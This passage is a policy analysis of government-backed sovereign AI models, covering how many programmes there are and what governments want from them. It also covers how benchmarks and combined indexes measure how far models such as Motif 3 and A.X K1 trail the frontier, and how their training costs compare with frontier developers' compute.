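# Sovereign AI models: national and university programmes, and whether they matter at the frontier

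## What sovereign AI models are and what governments want from them

A sovereign AI model is a large AI model that a government backs so that people in its own country can run it, change it and set the rules for its use. Governments in the Gulf, Europe and East Asia are paying for such models, and groups of universities are building them with public support. Switzerland has Apertus, South Korea has several models from competing consortia, and Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to build models in Arabic. Almost all of these models are well behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. American and Chinese companies own nearly all frontier models.

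### How developers make a model and how people use it

Sovereign models are foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, from translation to writing software. A foundation model is a neural network, made of simple calculating units arranged in layers. A number called a weight (or parameter) records the strength of each connection between two units. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights. The training software feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound and adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. The final weights contain everything the network has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run the model.

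The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. Pre-training gives the network its broad knowledge and uses enormous amounts of data and compute, the processing power of specialised chips. For leading systems, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then adapts the model for particular purposes, using less compute and more human labour. One common method is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. A developer can also fine-tune a model on answers from a stronger model, a method known as distillation. Distillation is cheap, but it requires a stronger model to exist already, so it cannot advance the frontier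 by itself.

Because the stages are separate, different organisations can carry them out. A government that can't afford pre-training can fine-tune an existing model on national data. Most of the sovereign projects that disclose their base model have done this with a foreign one.

A consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom built A.X K1 from scratch under a South Korean government programme. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the consortium pre-trained the model for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips. The training text came to roughly 10 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. The model has 519 billion weights but uses only 33 billion of them, called the active parameters, to process each token. The number of active parameters largely determines what the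 model costs to run, while the total number of weights determines how much memory the machines need.

Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Some recent models, known as reasoning systems, work through long intermediate steps before they answer, which improves the answers but requires more computing power for inference. A country may therefore own a good model and still lack the chips to serve it to its whole civil service.

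Most people use frontier models without having the weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers do the inference. The developer sees the request, sets the price, chooses which version of the model runs, and can close the account. When ZenteiQ, an Indian start-up with government support, released two small models, Sashikumar Ganesan of the company told a reporter that a service like ChatGPT does inference on a remote server, whereas an "air-gapped" model runs on a machine with no connection to outside networks. According to Sharma's *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models*, ZenteiQ's models can run on a phone with 6 GB of memory.

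Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may keep the training data and code secret. A fully open model, such as Apertus, also comes with its code and its training data, or the means to rebuild that data, so outsiders can check what went into it. Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them, which worries people who fear misuse but suits governments afraid of losing access. To get a better model, the owner of a copy must train it further or wait for somebody else to publish one.

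This ageing is one reason why possessing a model is not enough to control it. *Sovereign AI* (Shalabh Kumar Singh and Sengupta, 2025), written by two researchers at the consultancy Accenture in a personal capacity, points out that a government can seek sovereignty when a model is trained, when it is run, or both. Even a model that starts out wholly domestic may acquire foreign dependencies as its operators update it and connect it to outside services. Singh and Sengupta fault India for building inputs such as public compute without a coordinated way to audit and maintain models after release.

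### How many programmes there are

Sovereign AI has no agreed definition. CNAS counts a project if it has government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023, although 40 percent of the countries have just one project. Governments announced 41 of the projects in the first half of 2026.

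Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers makes up 59 percent of the 184 projects, models 32 percent and data projects 9 percent. CNAS puts the number of model projects at about 63, although 32 percent of 184 is 59. The difference may come from projects that fall into more than one category. These are counts of announcements, so they include plans as well as running projects, and a grant for one regional language model counts as much as a national programme.

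Other institutions define sovereign AI as a capacity that countries have to varying degrees. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, calls it the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI and rules out literal self-sufficiency. The CNAS test is better for counting sovereign AI projects, but the other two definitions are better for judging them, because a project can pass the test and leave the country about as dependent as before.

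Singh and Sengupta try to put the matter of degree into a formula. They give a country a score between 0 and 1 on each of four "pillars": data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and fit with national norms (N). The overall index is

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N,

where each w is the priority that a government attaches to that pillar and the four priorities add up to 1. Spending raises each score with diminishing returns. Control over models has an extra term:

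M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, up to a maximum of 1.

Here x is the money spent directly on models, a is how productively the country spends it, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. Since D and C multiply, a country with plenty of chips and no usable data gains nothing from the extra term. Money for data raises the index both directly and through M, and the effect through M grows with the country's compute. The full calculation also adds a benefit for openness to foreign partners and subtracts a cost for exposure to them. For Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the best setting is somewhere between isolation and full openness. The formula is more useful for organising the argument than for measuring anything, because the priorities are political choices.

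### The concentration behind the programmes

About 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI is in the United States and China. CNAS takes this figure from data on the location of large AI chip clusters, which the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025, so it is more than a year old. Ownership is even more concentrated. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in a speech to London Tech Week that five companies control 70 percent of the world's AI compute. The two figures can change independently. For example, an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi adds to the compute outside the two leading countries without reducing the company's share.

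Every stage described above uses computing power. A state with few chips of its own must rent them to train and run a model, or buy answers from a foreign company. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said in 2025 that there is "no such thing as happy vassalage".

### The aims that governments state

Continuity of access is a constant concern in the most recent documents. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led the American developer Anthropic to temporarily suspend two of its models for all users, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) treats as proof that the risk of losing access is real. CNAS reports that more countries are training their own models because they worry that foreign providers may cut them off. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Anton Leicht separates a complete cut-off from the milder dangers of a supplier that keeps raising its prices and one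 that rations a scarce service. Being able to switch between vendors deals with high prices, while rationing calls for several sources of inference or for domestic chips. Only the risk of a complete cut-off gives a government much reason to keep a model of its own in reserve.

Confidentiality is the aim with the clearest legal basis. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. Chatham House finds that concern about the act is growing even among American allies, and a Canadian government white paper warned about foreign legal claims on data stored in Canada. Keeping data in the country does not remove this risk if an American company runs the data centre. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, for which CNAS records a budget of $3.54 billion, is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate,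 but CNAS lists Oracle, an American company, as the operator. A ministry can protect its data better by running an open-weight model on its own machines with its own staff. It does not need to have trained that model, so confidentiality alone is a weak argument for a national training run.

Language makes a stronger case for sovereign models. General-purpose systems tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, and a developer who chooses the data can correct for this. Spain's Alia covers Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque, and Singapore's SEA-LION and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI serve the languages of Southeast Asia. Governments also want models that respect national laws and values and that officials can audit. Chatham House warns that authoritarian governments want alignment with national values too, which for them can mean controlling what a model tells citizens.

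Governments usually cite industry and skills together. Japan hopes that AI will offset a sharp fall in its working population. Germany's 2018 strategy calls for "Made in Germany" AI that builds on the country's existing industries. Some newer projects serve a single industry, such as a South Korean model for shipbuilding and a Taiwanese one for finance. A government may also want people at home who know how these systems work. Chatham House argues that such expertise helps a state understand the capabilities and risks of new systems and anticipate disruption, which would be useful even to a country that bought all its models abroad.

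Governments are most guarded about their defence aims. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 treats advanced AI as essential to the next generation of defence, and Israel invests in military robotics and autonomous warfare. CNAS also lists a French defence AI programme and a Ukrainian platform for defence data. Ganesan named defence and cybersecurity as possible users of his small offline models.

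Lastly, governments want bargaining power. Kendall told her London audience that Britain would gain leverage by being "a keystone in the global tech architecture" and an indispensable partner. A national model is only one possible way to become indispensable, and Britain has so far not relied on it. In Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce recalls that the group judged a "BritGPT" a poor use of taxpayers' money. The UAE won OpenAI's first data centre project outside the United States, and Chatham House attributes its appeal to cheap electricity and public wealth, without citing its models as a reason.

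### When a better rival matters

These aims place very different demands on a model, and much of the dispute about sovereign programmes comes from lumping them together. Leicht distinguishes the reasons for wanting good AI "in a vacuum" from the reasons for wanting AI that compares well with what others have. The first depend on a model's absolute level, meaning whether it does the job, and the second on its relative level, meaning whether it does the job as well as a rival's model.

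A model's usefulness for translating confidential files depends on its absolute capability, which doesn't fall when a laboratory releases a better model. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus for this purpose, and CNAS reports that the resulting model translates such documents better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Llama Scout is not a frontier model, and a frontier service might translate better than either. That hardly matters to the canton, which needs accurate translations produced in-house.

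Cyber defence is different because attackers and defenders both use AI to find flaws in software, and attackers can exploit a flaw that their model finds and the defender's misses. Leicht expects hostile states and criminals to have near-frontier systems, through theft, tricks that defeat a model's safeguards, or open weights. If he is right, a defender whose model was excellent two years ago may be highly vulnerable. Keeping up with rivals also matters in war, and in markets where the best product takes most of the sales. His example is high-frequency trading, in which firms pay for enormous infrastructure to gain microseconds.

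The effect of trailing therefore depends on the use. If a national model always stays a fixed time behind the frontier, the country gets each new ability late for an absolute task, but then keeps it. For a relative task, the country stays behind for as long as the contest lasts, however good its model becomes. Singh and Sengupta's index does not capture this difference because it measures control and has no term for what other countries' models can do.

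People disagree about how much of national life consists of relative tasks. Leicht thinks the share will grow, because AI will speed up competition and narrow the margins on which firms survive. He applies the point to government as well. An administration with weak tools could be overwhelmed by filings, legal challenges and synthetic media that others produce with strong ones. The newsletter Silicon Continent takes nearly the opposite view. Its *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that replacing a six-month-old model with today's best brings little gain in most applications, because what holds organisations back is redesigning the work, finding the data and overcoming resistance. Both arguments rest on expectations about how firms will behave, not on measured losses from using an older model. Silicon Continent's claim also covers a gap of about six months, and it would be weaker for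 a gap of two years.

Whether a model serves an absolute or a relative purpose depends on its use, so one model can do both. Ticino's translation model serves an absolute purpose inside the cantonal administration, but it would be a handicap for a company competing against rivals with better translation software. States can also gain in absolute terms while losing relative power. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht argues that Europeans could enjoy better products and cheaper goods and still become unable to refuse American demands over land, resources or military bases.

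Whether sovereign programmes can reach the frontier is therefore a separate question from whether they are worth having if they cannot. Governments have mostly not promised to reach it, and in Chatham House's survey of national strategies only the United States and China seek to dominate it. The second question is harder. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and America proves unreliable, any sovereign strategy that does not compete at the frontier is "sovereignty theatre". CNAS finds that every model in its index trained from scratch trails far behind the frontier, but that such models are adequate for particular jobs. Leicht would still have European allies keep a developer such as the French company Mistral as a shared fallback in case they lost access to frontier models.

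## Measuring how far a model trails the frontier

To know whether its model is six months or two years behind, a government needs a measurement that covers both that model and its foreign rivals. Several exist, and they can give quite different results for the same model.

### Size and single tests

The number of weights is easy to find but is a poor measure of how far a model trails the frontier. SK Telecom's A.X K2, the successor to A.X K1, has 692 billion weights, and LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion. Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, has 314 billion, of which only 13 billion are active for each token. *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (Money Today, 2026) reports that Motif 3 beat both by more than ten points on a widely used index. In August, the software developer Willison (2026) noted a more extreme case, in which Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion weights, came within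 a point of two other Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. Total weights and active parameters help an operator budget for memory and running costs, but neither measures how well the developer trained the model.

A benchmark measures ability directly, using a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. Each benchmark only separates models within a certain range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that every good model scores close to the maximum. Very hard benchmarks, in turn, fail to separate weaker models. On GDP.pdf, a model must meet every criterion that the markers set for a question about a long professional document. Motif 3 gets 5 percent, according to Opper's *Motif 3*, a page on a site that collects model scores.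 A much weaker model would score nearly the same, so the scores would show little about how far apart the two are.

The gap varies with the ability being tested. Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture, and its *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones on this task. On Epoch's general index, the gap is four months.

### Combined scores

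Two organisations publish the combined scores that people quote most. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models that took several of them, and a model earns a higher ECI by doing well on the harder ones. Models therefore don't all need to have taken the same tests. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that links a model's ECI to the score it would be expected to get. Such a curve usually has the form

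expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(E − d))),

where E is the model's ECI, d is the benchmark's difficulty and k is the steepness of the curve. A model with E equal to d should get half marks. If k is large, a small rise in ECI takes a model from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything, and the benchmark saturates quickly. Since the curves overlap, the scale can connect models that came out years apart and never took the same test. The price is abstraction: an ECI of 147 means nothing until somebody converts it back into benchmark scores or compares it with a known model.

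The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, and takes a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The average can hide large differences between categories. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scores 26.0 overall on version 5.0, but Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, calculates about 41 for knowledge work and 13 for science.

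The main danger with this index is that its content changes. Artificial Analysis has revised it seven times since version 4.1 came out in June 2026. Some revisions hardly matter. When the company changed the software that marks the answers in August, most models moved by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Other revisions replace whole tests with harder ones. Motif 3 had 47 points in August, while Opper gives it 33.6 on what it calls the previous version, probably 4.3.2. The tests had become harder, and there is no sign that the model had become worse. LG's first K-EXAONE scored 32 in January and K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31 in August, but these scores come from different versions of the index, so they don't show that LG made no progress in those seven months.

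Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses the same family of statistical methods as the ECI and is much better for comparisons over time.

### Local languages and long tasks

Both kinds of combined score can miss the abilities a sovereign model was built for. The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text. Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately with Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test of about 400 questions in each of 16 languages, including Arabic, Korean, Japanese and French. It omits Catalan, Galician and Basque, which Spain built Alia to serve. Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns 25 percent. With only 400 questions, a model that gets 80 percent has a margin of error of about four points either way, which is enough to hide a real difference between two good models. Picking the right option also doesn't show that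 a model can draft a clear letter in Korean or follow Swiss legal usage, so a ministry that needs those skills has to test for them itself.

Long autonomous tasks are the other weak spot. Governments increasingly want AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools. The largest knowledge-work component of the Intelligence Index, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. The agent gets many emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and has up to 500 turns to produce the finished files. Other AI models then judge the work, partly against a checklist and partly by comparing two submissions. Artificial Analysis converts the results into a chess-style Elo rating, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1,000. Opper gives Motif 3, the best Korean model, a rating of 992, which is almost level with that setting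 of a recent American model and a much better result than its 5 percent on GDP.pdf.

Even this test simplifies real work. Each task starts afresh, with standard reference files in place of the agent's own earlier output, so its mistakes don't carry over from one week to the next. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, also objects that general comparisons run coding tasks in a bare set-up with a fixed token budget and leave out the software environments in which developers train their models. A developer with a good environment may therefore offer its customers more than the index shows.

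### Turning a score into a lag

A lag in months is easier for a minister to understand than a score of 47 against 63, and there are two ways to measure the lag.

One way to measure how far a model trails the frontier is to divide the gap between its score and the best model's score by the rate at which the best score rises. Epoch estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 14 to 15 points a year, so each point represents about 25 days. Suppose that a national model has an ECI of 147 in September 2026, when the best model has 167. The 20-point gap is 16 months at 15 points a year, or 17 months at 14.

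The other method is to look up when a frontier model first reached that score. OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in April 2025, about 16 months before September 2026. The two methods agree here because the period is long enough to include many releases, which average out.

Measuring a lag by date and calculating it from the score difference can give different results when the gap is short. Epoch AI finds that the most capable open-weight models have trailed closed frontier models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. Dividing 8 points by the yearly gain gives a lag of between six and seven months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. If a single release took the frontier from 150 to 160 four months ago, a model at 152 is four months behind by date, although covering the 8 points would take more than six months at the average rate. Anyone who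 reports a short lag should say which method they used.

A lag also depends on the day it is measured. To measure the lag at release, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes each open-weight model's release date and subtracts the date when a proprietary model first scored as high on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Released weights don't improve, so a country that still relied on GLM-5.2 a year later would be more than 15 months behind. A programme that releases a model every two years can therefore report a short lag at launch, while its users face a much longer one for most of the time until the next release.

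### Where the sovereign models stand

Version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, current in August 2026, allows the fullest comparison. The South Korean news outlets Money Today and Edaily reported the Korean scores. Money Today attributes the top American score, 63, to Claude Opus 4.6, apparently by mistake, because LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* lists Claude Opus 5 at 63.1. The scores of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 follow from Willison's comparison. Several other sovereign models have scores only on later versions, so their scores should be kept separate from the August ones.

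| Model | Developer and country | Score | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, United States | 63 | 4.1.1 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI, China | 57 | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Z.ai, China | 53 | 4.1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | DeepSeek, China | 53 | 4.1.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (open-weight) | Alibaba, China | 52 | 4.1.1 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, South Korea | 47 | 4.1.1 |
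| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, South Korea | 42 | 4.1.1 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, South Korea | 37 | 4.1.1 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 35 | 4.1.1 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, South Korea | 31 | 4.1.1 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, South Korea | 33.6 | probably 4.3.2 |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models, UAE | 31 | 4.3.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | 5.0 |
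| Apertus 70B | Swiss public consortium | none | 5.0 |

The Emirati score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. If Opper's figure for Motif 3 is from version 4.3.2, the best Emirati and Korean models are within three points of each other. The top score on these later versions is less certain. LLMBase later listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released on 28 October, at 59.4 without naming the version, and by mid-November Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* placed Claude Fable 5.2 above it. K2 Horizon and Mistral Large 4 therefore probably score about half as high as the frontier, or lower.

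Apertus has no score on version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' page for the 2025 release, *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析*, lists neither a result nor a public API. *Apertus 70B Instruct*, on the price-comparison site CloudPrice, gives a score of 7.7 without naming the version, alongside results from tests that Artificial Analysis dropped in June 2026. Missing scores are common, and not only among sovereign models. When Raschka updated his gallery at the start of November, just 15 of its 110 models had a total on version 5.0, and 23 had no Artificial Analysis page. The table omits Saudi and Japanese models and the Emirati Falcon series, but they may still have independent scores.

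The sovereign models fall outside Epoch's four-month lag, which describes the most capable open-weight models. Any model that scores below those leaders on the same date must trail the frontier by at least as long, and every sovereign model in the August comparison scored below the leading Chinese ones. In yaroslavvb's data, GPT-5.4 had reached 51 by early March 2026, so when Motif 3 scored 47 in mid-August, the frontier had been above that level for at least five months. The true lag may be a good deal longer, and it must be longer still for A.X K2 and K-EXAONE 2.0.

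Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier has widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at three months and about 7 points. Using the same index, Interconnects estimates that the gap has been between three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A sovereign model can trail the leading Chinese models and still be ahead of most other open-weight models. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Motif 3 is comfortably ahead of Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the two best American open-weight models.

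### How benchmark claims go wrong

The table contains only scores that Artificial Analysis produced. Developers' own announcements usually sound better, for several reasons.

Leakage can inflate benchmark scores. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train on text collected from the web. If that text includes the questions and answers, a model can recall answers it could not have worked out, even when nobody meant to cheat. Translated copies and copies in discussion forums have the same effect and are harder to filter out. The best protection is a test that developers have never seen. In version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40 to 45 percent to make gaming harder, which still left more than half the weight on public material.

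The choice of rivals is a subtler problem, because a comparison can mislead even when every number in it is correct. The Korea Times (2026) reported LG's announcement that the first K-EXAONE had come top in 10 of the 13 tests in the government's model competition, with an average of 72. Digital Today gives 66.15 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which was one of two foreign models used for comparison, along with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Both were open-weight models at least five months old. On the Intelligence Index, K-EXAONE scored 32, behind six other open-weight models and all the leading closed ones. In the Emirates, K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) presents its model as the strongest fully open one and a rival to open-weight leaders "in its size class", and compares it with Qwen2.5-72B, which was more than a year old. Restricting a comparison by openness or size removes competitors, and almost any model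 can come first if the category is narrow enough.

Independent scores can also make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. The page on K2 Horizon describes the model as one of the leaders in intelligence because its score of 31 is far above its peers' median of 18, but those peers are only open-weight models with more than 150 billion weights, which excludes every closed frontier model. Country rankings have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis called South Korea a solid third in AI, but Money Today explains that the phrase refers to the number of competitive developers there, so the country can rank third even with a gap of 16 points to the top.

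Differences in test conditions are harder to spot. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* compares the model with rivals using Artificial Analysis's scores for them where they exist and IFM's own test runs otherwise. The paper discloses this, and also that it used English text-only portions of two benchmarks. Still, scores from two test set-ups can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the models. Official evaluators face similar choices. Interconnects argues that the tests picked by CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, strongly affect the gap it reports between open and closed models. One of those tests is CAISI's own private benchmark.

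Government incentives can also make a benchmark less reliable. In the second round of South Korea's competition, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user feedback for 25. The benchmark score included results from Artificial Analysis, which gives the consortia good reason to train for that index, and Edaily reports doubts about whether the index measures practical usefulness. A ministry can protect itself cheaply by keeping a few hundred of its own documents and questions private and testing every candidate on them, including the foreign open-weight models it could download for free.

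## What a national model costs, and what a frontier model costs

SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 in August 2026, when the best American model scored 63, but it cost far less to train. The size of the cost difference depends on what the quoted price covers. Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. But in December 2025 Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to projections from The Information cited by Epoch AI. That implies costs of nearly $10 billion for the year.

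### What the published price leaves out

A published training cost usually covers the chip time for the final run, which produced the released weights, and excludes most other costs.

The largest cost left out of frontier figures is experiments. Developers test designs on small models before committing to a long, expensive run. SK Telecom, for example, tested ways of keeping training stable on a version of A.X K1 with 20 billion weights, and dropped one design after it behaved unreliably in practice runs. American companies do the same on an enormous scale. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says they are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Of that, $5 billion went to research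 and development, probably mostly for experiments and unreleased models, and $2 billion went to inference.

Post-training is also missing from many figures. For A.X K1, SK Telecom prepared 2.9 million examples of direct answers and 4.6 million with written-out reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning, but its published compute budget covers only pre-training. Data preparation costs money too. For A.X K2, the company had a pool of about 16.2 trillion tokens, roughly twice what it could train on. To choose among them, it had a large model grade a sample of documents, trained a small model to imitate the grades, and ran the small model over the whole collection. The chip-hours reported for the final run don't include this work.

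Staff can cost nearly as much as chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the full development cost of several frontier models, including experiments. Computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64 percent, staff, including their equity in the company, for 29 to 49 percent, and energy for only 2 to 6 percent. Without equity, staff fell to 19 to 33 percent, which is probably a better guide for a national programme whose engineers don't expect large gains from company shares.

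Power is therefore a small part of the cost, but it can still determine whether a project is possible. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid, and getting such a connection can take years.

Unlike the other costs, inference costs continue for as long as people use the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines able to serve a government and its critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They give only an order of magnitude, but it is more than the final training run of many national models cost.

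### The bill for A.X K1

SK Telecom pre-trained A.X K1 for 73 days, starting on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and moving to 1,536 "after several days", according to its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Using 1,024 chips throughout would have taken 1.8 million chip-hours, and using 1,536 would have taken 2.7 million. Since the run used the larger cluster for nearly all of that time, the total is probably about 2.6 million.

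Its successor needed fewer hours on newer chips. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a planned budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or 0.86 million chip-hours.

Rental prices for these chips vary a good deal. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the H200 at $6.24 an hour in Seoul. The cloud company Nebius has charged $5.40 since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The latest figure, $6.88, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index behind it.

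| Price | H200 per hour | A.X K1 final run | B200 per hour | A.X K2 final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, until October 2026 | $6.24 | $16 million | $12.36 | $11 million |
| Nebius, from October 2026 | $5.40 | $14 million | $8.50 | $7 million |
| Market estimate, late November 2026 | $6.88 | $18 million | $9.52 | $8 million |

The AWS price for the B200 comes from other regions, such as Mumbai, because the list has none for Seoul. All three rates include electricity and the cloud company's margin.

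SK Telecom almost certainly paid less than the table suggests for A.X K1. It trained the model around the end of 2025, and H200 rental prices have risen since. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 160 percent rise between January and October 2026, based on data published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If every supplier's price rose that much, the same chip-hours would have cost $5 million to $7 million in January. But suppliers' prices don't all move together, and a company renting over 1,000 chips for ten weeks negotiates its own rate.

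The cost also depends on whether the programme owns its chips or rents them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues count only the value the chips lose during a run, plus 23 percent for the network that connects them. Pricing the same frontier runs at cloud rates gave figures about twice as high on average, so a government could announce two very different costs for one model and both could be correct. Staff add to the bill. If hardware makes up 61 to 76 percent of the total, as it did in their estimates excluding employee equity, a $16 million run implies a total of roughly $21 million to $27 million, not counting experiments.

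### The calculation in FLOP

Since rents move so much, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) gives a steadier comparison between models. When a network reads a token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. Training therefore needs about six operations per active weight for each token:

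FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For A.X K1, this formula gives 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 operations. SK Telecom had planned for slightly more, 2.5 × 10^24, based on 1,024 chips running for 75 days at an assumed 384 trillion operations per second each. The two figures are close enough for comparing A.X K1 with models that used many times more compute.

The cluster at first managed about 95 trillion operations per second on each chip, a quarter of the planned speed. SK Telecom attributes the problem mainly to the network connecting the rented machines. Its engineers split the model among the chips differently and switched some of the arithmetic to a less precise number format, which tripled the speed to 302 trillion. That was still a fifth below the plan, so the company had to add 512 chips to finish on time. Costs like this are hard to predict, and a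 team's first large run is likely to have more of them than later ones.

### How much more the frontier uses

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is about 250 times as much as A.X K1. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known. Most developers no longer disclose their training compute, so a larger run could easily have gone unreported.

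Other frontier models appear to have used much less. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 75 times A.X K1, but labels the estimate speculative. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25, or 17 times A.X K1, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1 × 10^26. Epoch derived that figure from Anthropic's remark about the model's cost, so the compute estimate and the remark are not independent evidence. The largest run also does not necessarily produce the best model. Transformer points out that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model.

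A.X K1's training run used between a seventeenth and a 250th as much compute as a frontier developer's run. The gap in total computing power is wider. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electric capacity that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so OpenAI has roughly 1,100 times the computing power of the H200 cluster that trained A.X K1. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $16 million, the price of A.X K1's final run, in about three and a half hours. Some of that money pays for answering customers' requests, but some also pays for experiments that a national programme can't afford.

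Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski report a later estimate by Epoch AI of 3.5 times a year since 2020. The compute used in these runs has grown faster than their cost, about fivefold a year, because each operation has become cheaper.

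It is less clear whether single runs are still growing at that pace. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that shortages of power, capital and data may be slowing the growth, and the lack of a known successor to Grok 4 after more than a year is consistent with this. But Epoch AI finds that total compute spending is still rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. If companies are moving money from one giant run to many experiments, reaching the frontier costs no less even if the final run is smaller.

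### Why falling costs do not close the gap

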